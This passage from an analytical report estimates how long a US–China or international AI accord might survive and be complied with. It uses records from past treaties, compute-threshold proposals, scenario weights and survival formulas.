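Existing studies can only partly separate these causes. The effect of end dates is the easiest to isolate, because a forecaster can change the counting rule and recalculate the rates. The effect of the number of parties is harder to isolate. Subject seems to matter little among treaties with many parties, but all six two-party treaties in the survival comparison limited missiles, warheads or missile defences between the same two rivals. Those six treaties all combined having two parties, strong reasons to cheat and dependence on the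 United States, so a forecaster can't tell from their record which of these ended them.

Two-party environmental agreements would be a much better test. The IEADB lists about 2,250 of them, many between friendly neighbours. If they end about as rarely as the large environmental treaties, rivalry must explain most of the fragility of the treaties between Washington and Moscow. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many have ended.

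There are also too few endings to separate the effects of the causes. A common rule of thumb in survival analysis is to have about ten events for each cause under study. The eight causes in the table would therefore require about 80 endings, or about 7,400 agreement-years at the observed rate, and the comparison here has 11. The 218 defunct organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data would be enough, but her data include no two-party bodies.

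In Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, which covers thousands of American agreements, Senate-approved treaties last longer than executive agreements. This could be partly because fewer of the treaties had planned endings. Koremenos objects that the study never accounts for how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Among the 76 agreements in her own sample that include the United States, executive agreements were far more likely to have an end date.

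Studies of treaty design have a similar problem. If negotiators add inspections and long notice periods where they expect trouble, treaties with those features will tend to have more trouble even if the features don't cause it. Laurens and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured conditions could explain both a treaty's design and how often it changes. They control for several measures of the underlying problem to reduce this risk, but such controls help only with conditions that researchers thought of and could measure.

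The studies also measure different outcomes, which explains some apparent contradictions. Bang-Jensen finds that states leave security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones, whereas arms control ranks as the most fragile type in the count of endings. Both can be right, because a single exit ends a two-party treaty, while a labour convention may survive dozens.

The causes are hardest to separate for compliance. No published study measures depth, selection and detection together across the four regime types, so nobody can say how much of the 46-point compliance gap between arms control and environmental agreements reflects how governments behave. The 10-point gap in survival is easier to explain, because most of it disappears when the six treaties between Washington and Moscow are excluded.

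## What range the records give for an AI accord

Which of these records applies to an AI accord depends on the kind of accord governments make, and the talks so far give only limited evidence of what kind that will be.

### Where the talks stand

US and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence") and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the next exchange was due by November.

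It isn't clear whether that exchange took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and set up a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. But there seems to have been no public report of a separate session by 24 November. Anyone who asked in September whether the exchange would happen by November would now have to decide whether the presidents' conversation counts.

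The meeting produced promises but no written agreement. Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details or timetable (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, which two Chinese ministries opposed. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

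These talks seem more likely to produce a joint statement than a treaty, at least in the near future.

### What people have proposed

Most proposals for an AI treaty are far more demanding than anything the two governments have discussed. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review proposals made since 2023 and find that most would regulate any model trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on a chip. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. The highest threshold is ten thousand times the lowest and equals the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk.

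Some proposals add stricter rules at higher levels of training compute. Bilge's proposal would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train one above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty with audits of models, information security and company governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause in development.

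José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas prefer a framework convention, a treaty that begins with general duties and adds specific ones later through protocols. Parties to the UN climate convention, for example, later added the Kyoto Protocol. To keep an AI convention from staying vague, they suggest naming the protocols at the start and setting dates for negotiating them. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy, the first binding international treaty on AI, is also a framework convention.

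Trager and his colleagues want an international body to certify countries that meet safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. These restrictions resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade rules. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick doubt that governments can agree on a treaty soon, and expect declarations and other nonbinding agreements to come first. The talks in Shenzhen are closer to what they expect than to any of the treaty proposals.

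### An earlier forecast from past agreements

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, used past agreements to estimate how long a US–China treaty on AI training would take to negotiate. He averaged the negotiating times of five reference classes, giving more weight to those he considered more relevant.

| Reference class | Weight | Average years |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 |
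| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Those on security that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest lowered this to about four, with a 90 percent range of two to eight, mainly because he expected negotiators to move faster for fear of a catastrophe.

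The nuclear inspection agreements have a large effect on Guest's average, which would be 3.3 years without them. They are also the least comparable class, because he measured the time from a country's joining the NPT until its inspection agreement took effect, but measured the other classes only until signature. The last class in the table is a subset of the one above it, so the five classes aren't independent. Guest recognised that this overlap made the spread of his estimates look too narrow, and he tried to allow for it.

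The four-year figure applies only if policymakers and the public in both the United States and China have become so worried about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures are possible. Even then, Guest gave only about a 40 percent chance that the two countries would seriously negotiate. He multiplied a 60 percent chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what to seek by a 70 percent chance that talks with China would follow. Both figures were judgements, because he could find no good data on how often states conclude the agreements they propose. Kreps's list of 48 proposed arms control agreements, 29 of which entered into force, is a partial substitute, though it probably omits many proposals that never got far.

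Guest's forecast stops at signature and the early months of implementation. The survival rates for the four regime types apply after that.

### Four versions of an accord

The proposals and the current talks suggest four versions of an AI accord, one for each regime type.

The verified US–China limit follows a case that *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works out in some detail. The two countries would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and conducting one without declaration and monitoring would break the agreement. A joint technical office would compare records of chip use with chip inventories, and could ask for access to a site if the evidence suggested cheating. The agreement is meant to warn each side about what the other is doing, so development could continue.

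The framework convention would be open to all states and would begin with general duties, with protocols added later. Under supplier coordination, the governments whose companies make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment would agree on common export controls. The joint statement would be a nonbinding text in which the United States and China promise some restraint, such as keeping humans involved in military decisions.

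Suppose each accord takes effect on 1 January 2028. The questions below are about 1 January 2038. Changing 2038 to 2030 or 2033 gives the two-year and five-year versions.

| Version | Question for 1 January 2038 | Resolves as "no" if |
|---|---|---|
| Verified US–China limit | Is the agreement, or a successor, legally in force? | A withdrawal has taken effect or the term has run out, and no successor is in force |
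| Framework convention | Is the convention in force? | The parties have terminated it, or membership has fallen below its minimum |
| Supplier coordination | Does the arrangement still exist? | Its members have closed it, or a founding member has left and the talks have collapsed |
| Joint statement | Do both governments still officially accept the statement? | Either has publicly renounced it |

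Each question also needs a named source that settles it. This could be the depositary's record for the treaties and official statements by the governments concerned for the other two versions. The wording should make clear that a suspended treaty still counts as in force, or forecasters would disagree about a case like New START after February 2023. The first question is slightly stricter than the survival rates it is based on, because those rates allow two years for a successor to appear and a question with a fixed date can't.

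### Survival after two, five and ten years

Applying exp(−λ*t*), where λ is the annual ending rate and *t* the number of years, to the rates in the main comparison gives these chances of survival:

| Version | Record | Annual ending rate | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified US–China limit | All arms control | 1.6% | 97% | 92% | 85% |
| Verified US–China limit | Washington and Moscow only | 3.9% | 93% | 82% | 68% |
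| Framework convention | Environmental | 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Supplier coordination | Export control | 1.2% | 98% | 94% | 89% |
| Joint statement | Nonbinding | 1.4% | 97% | 93% | 87% |

For the verified limit, 68 percent is a better starting point than 85, because this accord would also be a treaty between two rivals. The estimates for the four versions therefore range from 68 to 95 percent at ten years. At two years they range only from 93 to 99 percent, so the choice of precedent hardly matters in the short run.

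The 87 percent estimate for a joint statement may be too high for one between Washington and Beijing. Without the Basel accords and the Helsinki Final Act, the nonbinding sample is three nuclear agreements between adversaries. They had two endings in about 54 agreement-years, which gives a ten-year survival rate of 69 percent, almost the same as for the binding treaties between Washington and Moscow. Three agreements are limited evidence, but they suggest that about 70 percent is a reasonable starting estimate for a US–China accord that requires real restraint, binding or not.

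All these figures have the same wide margins of error as the records they are based on. An accord with a fixed term also needs a separate estimate of its chance of renewal.

### The chance that it survives and governments keep to it

Each question also needs a matching question about compliance. The next table lists a test for each version, along with that version's ten-year survival multiplied by a compliance figure.

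| Version | Test of compliance | Survival | Compliance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified US–China limit | Neither government has formally accused the other of an undeclared run | 68% | 50% | 34% |
| Framework convention | The treaty's committee doesn't list a named party as in breach | 95% | 96% | 91% |
| Supplier coordination | Every member has written the current chip thresholds into its own law | 89% | 50% | 44% |
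| Joint statement | An outside scorer finds that a named government has fully kept its promise | 87% | 50% | 43% |

The 50 percent compliance figure for supplier coordination is purely a judgement, because these arrangements have no public compliance rate. The test at least uses export lists, which governments publish and outsiders can check. Changing the compliance figure to anything from 20 to 80 percent would give a result between 18 and 71 percent.

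The other figures come from real records, but applying them to an AI accord also takes judgement. The 50 percent figure for the verified limit, which comes from the treaties between Washington and Moscow, could be too low for a ten-year forecast, because the accusations over the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START all came more than ten years after those treaties took effect. It could also be too high, because it leaves out Moscow's accusations against Washington. There is no good way to tell which error is larger.

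The 96 percent compliance figure for the framework convention comes from the Montreal Protocol's rate for a single year. An AI convention might lack that treaty's funding and penalties, though general duties would also be easier to meet. If compliance meant submitting plans on time, the closest precedent would be the Paris Agreement's 7 percent, and the combined chance would fall from 91 to 7 percent.

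For the joint statement, the 50 percent compliance rate from the G20's Rio summit applies to each government separately. If both Washington and Beijing must comply, and their conduct is independent, the compliance rate falls to 25 percent and the combined chance to 22 percent. Their conduct probably isn't independent, because each government watches the other, so the combined chance should be between 22 and 43 percent.

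### When nobody knows what form the accord will take

Before governments publish a text, a forecaster can combine the versions by giving each a weight, the probability that the accord will take that form. The chance of surviving *t* years is then

*S*(*t*) = Σ *wᵢ* exp(−λ*ᵢt*),

where *wᵢ* is the weight of version *i* and λ*ᵢ* is its annual ending rate. The weights have to add up to 1. With equal weights and the 3.9 percent rate for the verified limit, ten-year survival is

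(0.68 + 0.95 + 0.89 + 0.87) / 4 ≈ 85%.

Two other sets of weights show how much the result depends on the choice of weights. One is based on the current talks, which favour a joint statement. The other is based on a scenario in which a serious AI accident has pushed the United States and China towards a verified limit.

| | Equal weights | Current talks | After an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified US–China limit | 25% | 10% | 60% |
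| Framework convention | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Supplier coordination | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Joint statement | 25% | 60% | 20% |
| Two-year survival | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Five-year survival | 92% | 93% | 87% |
| Ten-year survival | 85% | 86% | 77% |
| Survives ten years and governments comply | 53% | 47% | 43% |

The weights are judgements, and a forecaster should revise them as evidence arrives. If the question requires American membership, Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", quoted by VOA, is a reason to keep the weight on a framework convention low. Once a text exists, the forecaster can drop the weights and use the rate for the kind of accord governments chose.

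It is tempting to average the ending rates first and then apply the formula once. This always gives a survival figure that is too low if the rates differ, because

Σ *wᵢ* exp(−λ*ᵢt*) ≥ exp(−*t* Σ *wᵢ*λ*ᵢ*).

Averaging the rates first understates survival because fragile accords tend to end early, and the accords that remain end at a lower rate than the original average. With equal weights, the average rate is 1.75 percent a year, which gives a ten-year survival of 84.0 percent instead of 84.6. That error is too small to matter, but it grows when the rates are further apart. If a forecaster thinks an accord is equally likely to have a termination rate of 20 percent a year or 0.5 percent, the correct ten-year survival is 54 percent, while averaging the rates first gives 36 percent.

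Even a correctly calculated average can mislead. With equal weights, the chance that an accord survives and governments comply is 53 percent, which isn't close to the estimate for any of the four versions (34, 43, 44 and 91 percent). Two forecasters could both report 53 percent, one because every version seemed uncertain and the other because a convention seemed safe and the rest doubtful. They would react very differently to news that governments had begun drafting a convention. It is better to publish the average with the weights and the four estimates.

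### How such forecasts go wrong

People can easily choose a precedent to fit a conclusion they already hold. A supporter of an AI treaty can cite the Montreal Protocol and arrive at 91 percent, while an opponent can cite the INF Treaty and New START and arrive at 34 percent, both using real data. A forecast that mentions only one precedent is a warning sign, especially if its author can't say what the estimate would be under another. Deciding how much weight to give each precedent, and writing it down before looking up the rates, makes it harder to favor a conclusion, even unintentionally.

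Another mistake is to apply the survival rates to accords that don't exist yet. An 85 percent forecast for the question "Will a US–China AI treaty be in force in 2038?" would be a sign of this, because no such treaty exists today. If there is a 30 percent chance that a verified limit takes effect at the start of 2028, and its ten-year survival rate is 68 percent, the chance that it will be in force in 2038 is about 20 percent. Treaties that take effect later would add to this, so the forecaster should estimate the chance that a treaty starts on each possible date and lasts until 2038, then add up the results.

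Dormant accords cause errors in the other direction. The ending rates above count them as survivors, so a forecast based on those rates can come true even if nobody has held a meeting for years. The problem is usually visible in the wording of the forecast question, which covers whether a text exists but not whether anyone still uses it. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could easily become dormant. Both governments might say in 2038 that it exists, even if neither had used or tested it for a decade.

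The pace of AI development creates the hardest problem, because a missile limit can stay meaningful for fifteen years but a computation threshold may be outdated in less than two. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil would have the parties review the threshold at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest reviewing it as often as every couple of months. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a threshold left unchanged for ten years would end up permitting models as capable as those that needed about 1,000 times as much computation at the start.

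The parties to an accord with a yearly review therefore have to agree many times. If they had a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each yearly update, and the chances were independent, they would agree on all ten updates in a decade only 35 percent of the time. Wassenaar's failure to add controls on advanced chips since 2022 suggests that 90 percent could be optimistic for a body that decides by consensus. A forecast that gives a ten-year survival rate but leaves out updates probably misses this risk. One remedy is to forecast separately whether the parties have revised the threshold in the past two years.

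### Whether to use these precedents at all

Some researchers consider nuclear agreements the best available guide. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give three reasons for relying on them: the stakes are comparable, they form the longest record of hostile superpowers building verifiable agreements, and AI researchers already know the main ideas. The long record is a good reason to use nuclear agreements in a forecast. Familiarity makes them useful for explaining the problem but doesn't help predict whether an AI accord would last.

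Fujimoto and Benz also repeat three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. AI is digital and lacks the physical weapons and large facilities of a nuclear program. AI also advances so fast that the technology may change before negotiators reach an agreement. These differences would make an accord harder to verify and cause it to become outdated sooner, which is reason to expect worse compliance and a shorter useful life than the nuclear record implies.

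The difference in verification between arms control and AI may be smaller than it seems, depending on what inspectors have to check. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable method can detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. But Daley proposes monitoring training runs, which need many chips and a lot of power, both of which are physical and fairly visible. A weakness of this approach is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation, and some models improve by doing more work when answering, without a new training run.

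Daley raises a deeper objection, that some nuclear treaties rested partly on parity, with each side accepting that the other could destroy it. If the winner of an AI race could gain a lasting monopoly, the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring that helped its rival catch up. The objection matters most for whether governments make an accord at all. If they sign one, both presumably expect to benefit, and the old treaties become a better comparison. But the objection would apply again if one country pulled far ahead after signing, so a widening lead would be a reason to raise the estimated risk of withdrawal.

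He also describes how Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between proving compliance and protecting secrets could make agreement harder. Governments that fear exposing how their laboratories work restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and domestic critics then demand more intrusive inspections. Something similar happened in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year for a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify, and it is still in force. Governments could likewise drop whatever they can't verify from an AI accord, which might then last a long time because it restricted so little.

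The argument for still using the precedents is that many of the reasons agreements end have little to do with technology. Single governments caused seven of the 11 endings in the main comparison, often after a change of leadership or an unrelated dispute, and elections could end AI agreements too. A forecaster who rejects all precedents also has little to rely on except intuition.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the historical rates but test how much the forecast changes if AI accords are more fragile. Doubling all four ending rates lowers survival under equal weights from 97 to 93 percent at two years, and from 85 to 73 percent at ten. The two-year forecast is therefore fairly reliable even if the precedents are a poor match, but the ten-year range should extend well below what the historical rates alone suggest.
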